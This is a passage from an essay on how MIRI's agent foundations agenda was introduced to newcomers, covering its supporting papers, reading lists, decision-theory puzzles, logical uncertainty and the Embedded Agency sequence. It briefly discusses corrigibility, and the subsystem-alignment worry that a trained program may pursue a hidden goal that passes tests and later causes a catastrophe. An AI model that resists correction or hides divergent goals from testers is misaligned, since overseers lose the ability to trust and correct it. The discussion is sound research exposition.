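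The first condition matters most to a beginner, because a problem that nobody knows how to approach is a poor place to start. The supporting papers fell short of what the agenda promised on this point. The agenda's first technical problem is naturalized induction, which means learning about a world that contains the learner. Soares (2015) described the difficulties in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* but conceded that "it is not yet clear how to approach" them. A reader of the guide who had been thinking about the problem wanted MIRI to concentrate on it, and thought it was not being discussed because nobody had a very good line of attack. Research on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other meets the condition better, because researchers already had a working model to extend.

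Other readers doubted that solving idealized problems first was a good plan. One pointed out that practical constraints often make a problem easier. Finding the shortest route through many cities is hard in general, but a particular map may have symmetries that make it manageable. The same reader had a friend in graduate school who invented axioms for an idealized physical theory and showed that they had many useful properties. The friend's adviser then proved that only a trivial theory satisfied them. Another reader answered that proving something impossible even under ideal conditions saves people from looking for a practical version. Both are right about some problems. A student choosing a problem from the agenda would do well to ask whether anyone has a non-trivial example that meets its idealized conditions.

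### The six supporting papers

Soares and several colleagues wrote the first of the six papers, *Corrigibility*. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) covered the second topic in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They also wrote *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, which MIRI announced as the third of six major reports. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares discussed how an agent could reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. Soares alone wrote the papers on world-models and value learning.

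| Paper | Problem | What a reader needs to know already | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corrigibility* | How to build an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off | Utility functions and expected value | A full solution to the shutdown problem |
| *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* | How to define the best action available to an agent | Conditional probability, causal diagrams, the prisoner's dilemma | What would follow if a fixed program gave a different output |
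| *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty* | How to reason about a known machine or program without running it | Probability theory and formal logic | Which impossible cases to consider, and how likely to think them at the start |
| *Vingean Reflection* | How an agent can trust a more intelligent successor | Formal logic, including Gödel's second theorem | How to trust a similar reasoner without running into paradox |
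| *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* | How to state the task of an agent that learns and acts inside its world | Turing machines (an abstract model of computer programs) and some probability | How to score such an agent, and how to find the objects it cares about in unfamiliar physics |
| *The Value Learning Problem* | How a machine could learn what people want | The basic idea of learning from labeled examples | How to notice what the examples leave unclear, and how to model the people giving them |

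The paper on world-models shows what a good overview can do for a beginner. Soares starts with a problem that someone has already solved, Solomonoff's prediction problem, and separates it into parts. The predictor sees one bit at a time and states a probability, A_t, that bit number t will be a 1. If the bit is a 1, the predictor scores log A_t, and if it is a 0, the predictor scores log(1 − A_t). The score is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and a large negative number for a confident mistake. Adding up these scores over all the bits from a program M gives S_M(A). The overall score is

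Σ 2^(−⟨M⟩) · S_M(A),

where the sum runs over all programs M and ⟨M⟩ is the length of M in bits. Anyone stating such a problem therefore has to decide which worlds are possible, how to score a predictor in each of them, and how much weight each world should get.

Soares then shows that all three choices become difficult when the predictor is part of the world. Most programs do not contain the predictor, and nobody has said precisely what it means for a program to contain one. It isn't clear how to score a predictor that can build new sensors or alter the world to make it easier to predict. The weights should favour simple worlds, but assigning them requires first specifying the possible worlds.

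The easiest repair is to have the predictor consider only programs that take at most t steps to produce each bit, and a beginner can follow why this fails. Running all of these programs takes the predictor more than t steps per bit, so a world that contains the predictor must also take more than t steps per bit. The predictor therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence.

Soares gives another example for agents that act as well as predict. An agent faces a box containing ten prizes. It can take one, or it can crack the box open and take all ten, which requires a very large computation. The box also has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Hutter's framework for AIXI cannot represent this game, because it assumes that an agent affects the world only through the actions it outputs, whereas here the agent's computation also produces heat.

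Readers need to know some notation for this paper, but it makes its argument in prose, and its open questions come directly from the comparison. This is probably the best way to introduce an unsolved problem to someone who has never worked on one.

### The annotated bibliography

Soares also compiled an annotated bibliography, published by MIRI in 2015, which sorted research under the agenda's six topics. Within each topic, he put the entries in a good order for learning it. The bibliography resembles the second half of his research guide, but it was for anyone who wanted to know the state of research in one of the six areas, whether or not they hoped to work at MIRI. The guide was meant to prepare future MIRI researchers, so he included basic textbooks and advice about workshops.

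The supporting papers also changed the guide. In the 2014 version, Soares said that MIRI was still writing its introduction to decision theory and that he knew of no good textbooks on logical uncertainty, so he sent readers straight to specialist papers and blog posts. After MIRI published the supporting papers, he put the relevant overview at or near the start of each topic's reading. The later entries are written for readers who already know what the problem is.

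### Decision theory, starting from a small program

To introduce decision theory in the guide, Soares wrote a universe a few lines long. Its agent can return One, Two or Three, and the outcome can be Lo, Med or Hi. The agent prefers Hi to Med and Med to Lo, but its model of the world is faulty.

| Action | Outcome in the agent's model | Outcome in the universe |
|---|---|---|
| One | Lo | Lo |
| Two | Hi | Med |
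| Three | Med | Hi |

The agent looks in its model for the action that leads to Hi, finds Two, and returns it. The universe then produces Med. Anyone who can see the right-hand column will say the agent should have returned Three.

Soares asks for a general procedure that would reach this verdict. Given the program for any universe, the program for an agent inside it, the available actions and the agent's preferences, the procedure would identify the best action. Running the universe once for each action does not work, because the program, including the agent, is fixed and the result is Med every time. To find out what Three would lead to, someone has to write a different program in which the agent returns Three, and the original does not determine how to write it.

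In this small case the choice makes no difference, because correcting the agent's model and overwriting its last line would both produce Hi. The choice matters when something else in the universe depends on the agent's code. Suppose two copies of the agent play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. The answer to "what if it had cooperated?" then depends on whether one changes the output of one copy or both.

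Soares and Fallenstein start their overview paper with the two standard answers to this question. Evidential decision theory tells an agent to suppose, for each action, that it has learned it will take that action, and then to choose the action with the best expected outcome. This causes trouble when the agent is a fixed program. If it knows its own code well enough, it gives probability zero to every action it won't take, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined.

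The paper uses a story about blackmail to show that uncertainty about the action does not remove the difficulty. An AI system that trades on the stock market assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the system perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. He sends a message demanding $100 million only if either there is no scandal and he predicts that the system will pay, or there is a scandal and he predicts that it will refuse. The message explains all of this. An evidential reasoner that receives it concludes that there is no scandal if it pays and that there is one if it refuses, so it pays, although paying has no effect on whether a scandal has occurred.

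A system that would pay loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, an average of about $100.2 million. A system that would refuse loses $150 million only when there is a scandal, an average of $0.6 million.

Causal decision theory avoids this mistake by considering only what an action causes. In a diagram of causes and effects, one cuts the links leading into the agent's action, sets the action by hand, and works out what follows. Soares and Fallenstein test this method on the game between two identical programs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect (betray each other), while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. A causal reasoner treats the other player's choice as settled, with some probability p of cooperation. It expects 2p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 from defecting,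 so it defects whatever p is. Both copies reason this way, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have got by cooperating.

The copies do not need to be perfect. If the other player makes the same choice 90% of the time, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2.

Soares and Fallenstein explain why a clever machine would not completely fix such a flaw itself, which supports the agenda's condition that the work be impossible to delegate. A causal reasoner that expects to be copied will rewrite itself beforehand to cooperate with its copy, because rewriting itself now causes the copy to cooperate later. Once the copy exists, the reasoner has no reason to make the change. So the machine fixes its behaviour only in situations that begin after it rewrites itself, and the flaw remains in those that began earlier.

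A blackmailer who had already stolen the machine's original code could exploit this. In the paper's example, he threatens to release a virus that will cost the machine $150 million unless it pays him $100 million, and he will act only if he expects it to pay. If the machine rewrote itself to refuse, he would leave it alone. But it treats his prediction as beyond its control, so it expects refusing to lose it an extra $50 million. On one way of drawing the diagram, it would pay up to $49 million to avoid rewriting itself.

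Soares and Fallenstein then introduce two ideas that avoid these results. The first is policy selection, in which an agent chooses the best overall rule for responding to whatever it might observe, and follows it. Refusing blackmail is the best rule because nobody bothers to blackmail an agent that follows it. The second is to ask what would happen if the agent's algorithm gave a different output everywhere it runs. For the two copies, this means changing both outputs at once. The programmer Wei Dai combined these ideas in updateless decision theory (UDT). The second idea is hard to make precise, and the paper leaves it as an open problem, because nobody has a satisfactory rule for deciding what else changes when a fixed algorithm gives an output that it does not actually give.

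The paper's starting point is disputed. Many decision theorists think it is rational to defect against a perfect copy of oneself, since one's own choice can't affect what the copy does. Soares and Fallenstein report this view and reject it because agents that follow it do worse. Readers who don't judge decision theories by how well their agents do will see less wrong with causal decision theory and find fewer open problems in the paper. The guide partly offsets this by recommending a textbook on the wider field first.

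This is the order in which Soares placed the reading:

1. Martin Peterson's textbook on decision theory, or a shorter set of questions and answers by Muehlhauser. For game theory there is a textbook by Steven Tadelis, which Soares said he had not read himself, or an online introduction by the blogger Scott Alexander. Boolos's book covers provability logic.
2. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*.
3. Daniel Hintze's paper comparing UDT with other theories, followed by Fallenstein's version of UDT that uses probabilities.
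4. Two pieces on UDT's faults. In the first, Vladimir Slepnev shows how an agent can choose badly because of "spurious proofs". A statement such as "if I do this, the result will be terrible" counts as true in logic whenever the agent does not do it, so an agent that finds a proof of it too soon may avoid a good action for no real reason. In the second, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen describes a partial repair.
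5. The paper by Barasz and colleagues on programs that cooperate through proofs.

For readers who found that the overview "moves too quickly", Soares listed four blog posts as an easier route. In the first, Yudkowsky explains why cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not automatically the right choice. In the second, Soares uses the same game to show why non-causal connections matter. In the third, Yudkowsky discusses Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects a person to take that box and leave a smaller, visible sum behind. He argues for choosing decision theories by how well their followers do. In the last, Soares argues that situations like Newcomb's problem are common because people constantly guess how others make decisions.

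The easier route leaves out the definitions and the blackmail cases, but a reader who finishes it will understand what the overview is about and can then go back to it. The overview contained nearly everything in the early posts in which Dai and Slepnev developed UDT, so Soares kept those posts on his list only for their historical interest.

### Logical uncertainty and the black box

Soares's example of logical uncertainty was the ball in the closed box, where a reasoner has the blueprint but has not worked out which chute the ball will leave by. Soares and Fallenstein note that one can write a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when the ball leaves by the top chute, so the reasoner's task becomes giving that sentence a probability. In the standard approach, which goes back to work by Jerzy Łoś and Haim Gaifman in the 1950s and 1960s, a reasoner spreads its probability over complete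 and consistent descriptions of what is true in arithmetic. But if the ball does leave by the top chute, every such description includes that sentence, because it can be proved with enough patience. The reasoner must therefore give the sentence a probability of 1 from the beginning, as if it had already worked out the answer.

A limited reasoner has to consider descriptions that only look consistent so far. It might give half its probability to the top chute and half to the bottom one, although one of these is impossible. As it traces the ball past each lever, it discards any description in which it finds a contradiction. The reasoner still needs a precise account of which impossible descriptions to consider and what starting probabilities to give them. Hutter and colleagues had proposed starting probabilities with attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Demski proved that no computer program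 could even approximate them. Demski and Paul Christiano had each proposed others, but Soares and Fallenstein thought that neither proposal was fully satisfactory.

For this topic Soares recommended more probability theory first, adding four chapters of William Feller's textbook to the opening chapters of Jaynes. The overview paper comes next, followed by four papers in this order:

1. Gaifman's early paper, in which a reasoner may not know which description of the world is correct but knows everything that follows from each one.
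2. The paper by Hutter and colleagues, which assumes infinite computing power.
3. Demski's paper, whose starting probabilities a computer can approximate.
4. Christiano's paper, which includes some early practical considerations and further open problems.

Each paper comes closer to a reasoner that someone could build, so a student can see which assumption the next researcher was trying to remove. Soares did not suggest an easier route. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, later described a computable algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves those probabilities over time, but nobody added it to this list.

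### How readable the papers were

Soares did not intend the guide to persuade anyone that its topics mattered. When he released it, he wrote that it was for readers "already extending us significant charity", and in the later version he sends people who want reasons to the agenda and its supporting papers. The beginners' guide therefore left out the argument, which was in an agenda written for specialists, so a student who wanted to start from the problems needed both.

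The reading on Vingean reflection was the hardest to use. In 2014 the first MIRI paper on the topic was Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, about agents that build successors similar to themselves. Soares called it "a little choppy" and offered his own walkthrough. Once *Vingean Reflection* was available, he listed it first and moved the tiling paper below the main list as an "older, choppier introduction". Below that were poorly explained technical reports, including Fallenstein's paper on an infinitely descending sequence of theories, so newcomers had the least help with what Soares named as one of MIRI's favoured partial solutions.

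Few first-hand comments on the overviews survive, but those on the logical uncertainty paper are informative. A graduate student from another science asked whether logical uncertainty was the same as fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. The student also thought the phrase "impossible possibilities" was a contradiction in terms. The paper describes a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, an American name for a comically complicated device. The student looked up the term and wondered why a joke needed scientific study. Another reader asked how the machine in the box differed from an opponent's poker hand.

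Soares answered the poker question by saying that not knowing the opponent's cards is ordinary uncertainty, while not having worked out which hands those cards can make is logical uncertainty. For the student, he gave the example of a short program that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, that is less than a googol (10^100) symbols long. Someone can understand every line of this program and still have no idea what it will output. One of the two possible outputs is logically impossible, but nobody knows which. He also explained that fuzzy logic is only loosely related, because in logical uncertainty every statement is either true or false.

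A reader with more training corrected a misplaced minus sign in a formula and questioned how the paper tests proposals for starting probabilities, and Soares agreed with part of the criticism. The agenda's introduction was posted on a forum for people interested in effective charity, and one reader thought that MIRI had become better at communicating. Words like "friendly" and "unfriendly" had once made MIRI's claims seem silly to this reader, who hoped for less jargon and fewer jokes.

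There is little outside expert assessment of the overviews. A shorter version of the decision theory paper was accepted at a 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence. Soares doubted that MIRI would submit the logical uncertainty overview for peer review, since it mostly described the field. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, covers later technical work, such as a paper on getting a theorem-proving program to reason about itself. The reviewers were specialists judging new results, so their reviews don't show whether a beginner would understand the overviews.

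The graduate student's comments are better evidence on that question. The student wrote that Soares's reply had cleared up many things, and suggested that the paper's introduction discuss the earlier research so that lay readers could tell MIRI had not made up all the terms.

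## Plain explanation first: the Embedded Agency sequence

A short reply from Soares helped the graduate student more than MIRI's paper on logical uncertainty had. If most newcomers are like that student, poor explanation has kept more people out of agent foundations than difficult mathematics has, and good writers could help many of them enter the field.

John Wentworth argued in *Call For Distillers* (2022) that many technical alignment researchers are mediocre or worse at explaining their results, and that even the good explainers need a lot of time. For example, he had the rough mathematics for a result on abstraction about two months before he posted it, because a decent explanation took that long to write. Even then he doubted that the explanation was good, and he still had no post on why the result was interesting. Explaining results takes time away from research, so explanations often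 go unwritten.

Poor explanation does the most harm at the start. A student who doesn't yet see why a machine would have trouble reasoning about its own choices can't judge whether a logic textbook is worth the effort. Demski and Garrabrant wrote their 2018 introduction for non-specialists, and even its name was meant to be easier to understand. MIRI had been calling the subject "naturalized agency", but changed the name after its staff noticed that computer scientists kept asking what "naturalized" meant and that the answer was always "embedded".

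### Three forms of one introduction

Demski and Garrabrant published their introduction as a hand-drawn sequence, a longer text and a paper. They posted the first drawn part, *Embedded Agents*, on 29 October 2018 and the complete text on 15 November. The paper followed in early 2019.

The drawn version is a kind of comic, with an introduction and a part for each of the four groups of problems. It uses handwritten text, pictures of robots, and colours that link related problems. LessWrong lists Demski and Garrabrant's complete text as a 54-minute read and the first drawn part as a one-minute read, presumably because the site counts typed words and the drawings contain almost none. At first the image files were so large that one reader finished each picture before the next had loaded, and the site's staff had to compress them.

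The text covers the same topics as the drawings in the same order, with more examples and more of the connecting reasoning. The paper is a lightly rewritten copy of the text, with "robot" changed to "AI system" in the first sentence, "I" changed to "we", and academic citations added. A reader can finish the drawings quickly and decide whether the subject is interesting, but anyone who wants to check an argument needs one of the longer versions.

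### One contrast and four groups of problems

All three versions begin with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. He is clever enough to hold the entire game in his head. He can be unsure only about which game he is playing, so he keeps every possible game in mind and rules some of them out as he plays. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can alter his brain.

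Emmy is part of the world she acts in. Her own decision is a fact about that world, and since she will only ever take one action, it is unclear what it means for her to choose an action that is "better" than the others. Demski and Garrabrant write that Alexei can poke his universe and see what happens, whereas "Emmy is the universe poking itself". They use Hutter's AIXI as the mathematical version of Alexei. They feel that AIXI lets them understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well.

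They then list four differences between the two characters, and each difference leads to a group of open problems.

| Alexei, outside his game | Emmy, inside her world | Problems that follow |
|---|---|---|
| The game is a function of his button presses | Her choice is part of the world, so she has no such function | Decision theory |
| He can hold every possible game in his head | She is smaller than her world and can't store an exact model of it | Embedded world-models |
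| He can treat himself as unchanging | She can improve herself or build a successor | Robust delegation |
| He can treat himself as a single indivisible thing | She consists of parts, which may work against one another | Subsystem alignment |

Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four groups as separate. Emmy can improve herself only because she is made of parts. A world much larger than she is may also contain copies of her, in which case she can't say exactly where her own actions end and the rest of the world begins.

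A beginner reading the agenda had to learn a separate reason for each problem, but a reader of Embedded Agency who remembers Alexei and Emmy can work out roughly what the problems are.

### Taking five dollars when ten are available

Alexei can simply pick the button presses that lead to the highest reward. Demski and Garrabrant use an example with no uncertainty to show how much worse Emmy's position can be.

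An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own program and the program of the universe, which simply pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent's program has three steps:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes 5, the universe pays x, and if the agent takes 10, the universe pays y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
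2. On finding a proof of a statement in which x is greater than y, take the 5.
3. If the search ends without one, take the 10.

If the search lasts long enough, the agent always takes the 5, although one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the 10. The reason is Löb's theorem, by which a system that proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P. Here P is the statement "if the agent takes 5, the universe pays 5, and if the agent takes 10, the universe pays 0".

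- Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent eventually finds it, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the 5.
- The universe then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
- The second half begins "if the agent takes 10", which the agent doesn't do. In standard logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. So the second half is true as well.
- Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. This argument relies only on the two programs, so the agent's proof system can carry it out.
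- By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

The system has proved nothing false. It can also prove the sensible statement "if the agent takes 10, the universe pays 10", because that follows from the universe's program. Both statements about the 10 are vacuously true because the agent never takes it, but the agent's program acts on the one that makes the 10 look worthless. A longer search doesn't help, since it will still find the proof. This is a spurious proof of the kind that Slepnev described. A student who has followed the argument that Löb's theorem lets two programs cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma already has the tools to follow this one.

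They admit that they "slightly cheated", because the program takes the 5 whenever it finds a suitable proof and the 10 only by default. A fairer agent would look for proofs about both actions and take the action with the higher proven payoff. If it looked for short proofs first, it would take the 10, since a very short proof shows that each bill is worth its face value. But someone could replace the universe with a program that does the same thing in a more complicated way. A genuine proof would then have to deal with the added complexity and the spurious proof would not, so the spurious proof would be shorter and the agent would take the 5 again.

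Demski and Garrabrant argue that a little uncertainty does not solve the problem, though many people suggest it because no machine can be certain its hardware will do what its program specifies. An agent that is 95% sure it is facing this choice can make the same mistake within that 95%. Uncertainty can also lead to silly reasoning. An agent that almost always turns left may believe it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so conclude that turning right is disastrous.

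A better remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes every action some small fraction of the time and learns from the results. It works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Even then, an agent can learn the wrong lesson, because doing something once at random may have different consequences from being the kind of agent that does it. Suppose an exploring agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its program. The interviewer couldn't have predicted an occasional random theft and may see no point in punishing it. If the agent concludes from this that stealing is worthwhile and makes a habit of it, the interviewer will see the habit in the program and refuse to hire it.

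People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who is certain to take the ten dollars can still imagine taking the five, perhaps by thinking "I'd have to be blind!", and the absurd explanation does no harm because the five still looks worse. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that people make decisions in a way nobody has yet described precisely.

One reader suggested avoiding the problem with a relevance logic, in which a false condition does not automatically make an "if" statement true, so the proof of P might fail. This is a real research suggestion, and it shows that an interested reader could get from the introduction to a possible line of attack. Another reader asked how Emmy could ever know her own program perfectly, which misses the purpose of the example. Demski and Garrabrant think that if nobody can say what "would have happened" with only two bills and complete information, the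 idea itself must be unclear, whether or not real machines will know their own actions in advance.

### From decisions to the other three groups

Demski and Garrabrant order the longer versions so that the best available answer to one group of problems fails because of a problem in the next group. The last example in the decision theory part is a card game. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses the least by stating the probability he believes.

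Suppose Alice's card is low. If she shows it, Bob states 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high and state 1, and she will lose a dollar. On average, she loses 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always states one half, and she loses 25 cents each time. Updateless decision theory gives the better answer because an agent following it does what its earlier self would have committed to. But this requires the earlier self to have thought of every situation in advance, which Alexei could do and Emmy can't, since she is smaller than her world.

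This leads to embedded world-models. In Bayesian learning, such as Solomonoff's method, an agent shifts probability among a fixed list of hypotheses. One guarantee holds even if every hypothesis is wrong. If a hypothesis starts with probability 1/8, the agent's total prediction score, measured in bits, can never fall more than 3 bits behind that hypothesis's score, since 2³ = 8. Most stronger guarantees require the true world to be on the list, a condition called realizability. Without it, the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and its conclusions about causes may be wrong.

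Emmy's list can't include the truth in full detail, because that would include a full description of Emmy, which would have to be as big as she is. (A reader objected that a fractal contains perfect miniature copies of itself. Another replied that this works only for infinite objects, and computers have finite memories.) Size isn't the only difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of an unfinished road for builders who will read the map and then build something different, so no map can be correct. Players of rock-paper-scissors who could predict each other perfectly would have the same problem, which game theorists avoid by having each player choose each move with probability 1/3. *Reflective Oracles*, by Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, similarly describes idealized machines that can answer questions about machines of their own kind, and that answer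 at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction.

Demski and Garrabrant also explain logical uncertainty with two images. Probability is like a scale with a weight for each possible world, and an observation removes some of the weights. Logic is like a tree that grows from its axioms and never stops. A reasoner who hasn't followed a branch of the tree doesn't know on which side of the scale to put a weight. Bayesian reasoners are supposed to be immune to any series of bets that is certain to lose them money, but someone who has explored more of the tree can always construct such a series. One idea behind logical induction is to require immunity only to bets that depend on parts of the tree that are quick to compute. The explanation takes a few sentences, and a beginner can follow it without seeing the algorithm.

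The same guarantee against losing bets was also the main argument that an agent would not work against its later self. Emmy can't follow Bayesian rules exactly, so she needs some other reason to trust her future self. Under robust delegation, Demski and Garrabrant treat trusting a later self and trusting a machine she builds as one problem, because both are other parts of her world. This requires Vingean reflection, which is like planning a drive to a new city and trusting one's future self to work out each step. They also describe the problem from the other side, with a clever machine trying to help a toddler. The toddler may want things that make no sense, and the machine could make the toddler seem to want almost anything by asking the right questions.

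Emmy also has to tell her successor what to aim for, and any measure she gives it will be imperfect. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone tries hard to increase it. Demski and Garrabrant describe four ways in which this happens:

- In the regressional kind, the measure is only loosely related to the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will find that they play less well than the general trend suggested.
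- In the extremal kind, strong optimization reaches unusual cases in which the old relationship no longer holds.
- In the causal kind, the measure and the goal go together, but raising the measure does nothing for the goal. Carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain.
- In the adversarial kind, another agent deliberately manipulates the measure.

One proposed defence is a quantilizer, which optimizes only up to a point. Someone first supplies a trustworthy range of actions, meaning that the measure overestimates their value by at most c on average. The quantilizer then picks at random from the best-looking fraction f of them. In the worst case, all of the error falls within that fraction, so the expected overestimate is at most c/f. Picking from the top 10% risks an expected error of up to 10c, and picking from the top 1% risks up to 100c. Demski and Garrabrant like this idea but point out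 that nobody has said where the trustworthy range comes from. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build successors that are quantilizers.

Subsystem alignment concerns the parts that make up Emmy. She may give part of a job to a part of herself, and a part that cares only about building stairs may do so at the expense of the house. Parts that nobody designed are harder to guard against. When engineers don't know how to solve a problem, they often search many possible programs for one that does well, and the search may find a program that pursues a goal of its own. That goal only has to agree with the engineers' goal on the cases they checked. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a system that looks for a pizza-maker and finds something that enjoys kneading dough. They also point out that evolution favoured organisms that reproduce, but produced people who want many other things.

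They use a puzzle to show why testing might not catch such a program. Suppose a safe program prints only 1s, and printing a single 0 is a catastrophe. Nobody can understand the code, so the only test is to run each program and watch. Some programs of length L print 1s for a long time before printing a 0, and the longest such delay grows faster with L than any function a computer can calculate. Watching a program print 1s is therefore weak evidence about what it will do later, and much weaker for longer programs. This is the worst case, and real systems could be easier to judge, but the puzzle gives a mathematical reason for the agenda's warning that good behaviour in tests proves little.

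### The August 2020 revision

MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* announced a major update to the sequence, with new discussions of epsilon-exploration, reflective oracles, logical uncertainty, Goodhart's law and rare catastrophes. Demski said he was excited about the update because the old version had often "gestured at an idea" without really explaining it. He thought the new version gave the real version of the problem in those places.

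Most of the changes were the kind a teacher makes after teaching a course once. Demski slowed down the introduction to the five-and-ten problem, put the reason for it first, and stopped jumping between topics. He gave full sections to epsilon-exploration and to problems involving copies and predictors, which had each received a few sentences. He explained oracle machines before discussing reflective oracles. The extremal form of Goodhart's law now follows the regressional form so that readers can compare them, and he explains quantilizers step by step. The argument about the program that prints 1s is new.

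Other changes corrected the content. The first version called one statistical method "the end of the story" for regressional Goodhart. Demski removed this claim and added that the method can fail because the calculation is often too long to carry out or because it relies on realizability. He also corrected a formula that had two letters swapped.

The revision supports Wentworth's view that explaining takes a long time. Demski and Garrabrant knew the subject as well as anyone, and readers had already praised the sequence, but Demski still found many places where he thought it hadn't explained the problem. Some of his additions appear only in the longer versions, so a newcomer who reads only the drawings will miss, for example, the question of whether people make the five-and-ten mistake and the comparison between building a successor and choosing an heir to a throne.

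### What readers said

One reviewer of *Embedded Agents* wrote that it was "the first time I felt I understood MIRI's research". Another called it the friendliest explanation of MIRI's agenda that existed in 2018, and a third said its terms had become part of their basic intellectual toolkit. A reader with no technical background, who was researching a novel, found it easy to follow.

In LessWrong's *2018 Review*, a vote on the best posts of that year, *Embedded Agents* came first out of 75. Only 59 of 430 eligible members voted, and a typical post received votes from 17 of them. The organisers thought that so few votes made the middle of the ranking unreliable, but that the posts at the very top were unlikely to have ended up much lower. The voters were established members of a site that had discussed MIRI's work for years, so the result doesn't show how newcomers would receive the sequence.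 Outside LessWrong, Adrià Garriga Alonso gave a talk on Demski and Garrabrant's subject at Cambridge University's engineering department in January 2019.

The sequence left open why the work mattered for safe AI. One reader of *Embedded Agents* asked what percentage of the alignment problem it covered and what the other large pieces were. Garrabrant declined to give a percentage because he led MIRI's agent foundations team and didn't want people to take his answer as an official defence of his own research. He said the sequence mostly repackaged the agenda's list of problems as one central mystery. He thought agent foundations was to other alignment research as science is to engineering.

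He illustrated this with a story by another researcher, Evan Hubinger. Garrabrant had asked Hubinger how a fixed number of very simple robots, able to signal to others nearby, could explore any maze. Hubinger proposed solutions, looked for mazes where they failed, and revised the solutions. Garrabrant would instead have proved everything he could about the robots until one of his results turned out to be the solution. He thought his way of doing research was more likely to help if advanced AI was still a long way off, or if the field changed a great deal in the meantime. Asked about the other large pieces of the alignment problem, he answered, "That is what I am trying to figure out."

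This is a candid reply, but it gives a newcomer little help in choosing between agent foundations and something else. Demski and Garrabrant similarly say at the end of the paper that they have treated the subject as an intellectual puzzle, and they leave out the long argument about whether AI developers will need these insights. They don't expect a specific AI to fail because it is "bad at counterfactuals". They worry that developers may build very capable systems while relying on confused ideas about what an agent is. By 2019 MIRI was advising people to start with the sequence, so the first thing many newcomers read left out the argument for the subject's importance.

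Some readers weren't persuaded that there was a mystery. One pointed out that Hutter had already proposed computable versions of AIXI and complained that Demski and Garrabrant had mixed up defining intelligence with building it. Demski and Garrabrant answer this in the longer versions with an imaginary argument between a programmer and a theorist. The programmer complains that nobody could run the theorist's model, and the theorist replies that it is meant only to explain something that will also matter in programs people can run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist. They object that AIXI works by being larger than its world, so making it smaller and faster would not turn it into a theory of Emmy. Another reader was surprised that they hadn't cited Pearl's work on causality, the standard treatment of what would happen if someone acted differently.

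### What the sequence can't teach

Demski and Garrabrant set no exercises and only outline their proofs. In the five-and-ten example, they state Löb's theorem in one sentence, explain why a proof of P would make P true, and then say that the agent can prove all of this. A reader who doesn't know why the theorem holds, or why a formal system could follow such an argument, has to take these points on trust. Similarly, someone who has read the sequence can say what problem reflective oracles solve but couldn't construct one or check that it works.

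The praise fits this description. Readers said that they understood what MIRI was doing, that the questions seemed to be the right ones, and that they had gained useful words and pictures. No reader quoted here said that the sequence had enabled them to solve a problem. One reviewer valued it for supplying intuitions that they couldn't get from the formal work because their command of it was too weak, but the sequence did not improve that command.

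The case for plain explanation is strong for the first few hours of study, because a person can find out in an afternoon whether they care about the subject. Finding that out by following Helm's course list would have taken years. The case is much weaker for training researchers, because a student who wants to go further needs something like Garrabrant's fixed-point exercises.

### Walkthroughs and distillers

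Soares had already written a walkthrough of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on tiling agents, for readers who have decided to read that paper and are having trouble with it. Alexei and Emmy, the examples in Embedded Agency, are more useful to someone who hasn't yet decided whether to read it.

Demski also illustrated a single result, in *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*. It concerns a reasoner who updates its beliefs about mathematics whenever it sees a proof, and whose beliefs someone can push up and down by choosing which proofs to show it. The post was the only one of the 75 in the *2018 Review* that nobody voted against. He followed it in 2020 with *Radical Probabilism*, which MIRI described as an overview of what good reasoning looks like without Bayesian updating. It is a useful next step for a reader who has learned from the sequence why Emmy can't be a Bayesian and wants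 to know what she could do instead.

These writers were explaining their own field, and often their own results. Wentworth wanted people to specialize in explaining other people's research, a job he called distillation. He described two kinds of distiller. An independent distiller takes published research and adds motivation, new examples and the "key intuitive story" behind the mathematics. His example was Rob Miles, who makes videos about alignment research. An adjunct distiller works with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up their thinking, which saves the researchers time and may improve the research. Mark Xu had done this for Hubinger and Christiano. For both jobs, he thought the scarcest skills included inventing an example while reading a proof and seeing the simple idea inside a long argument.

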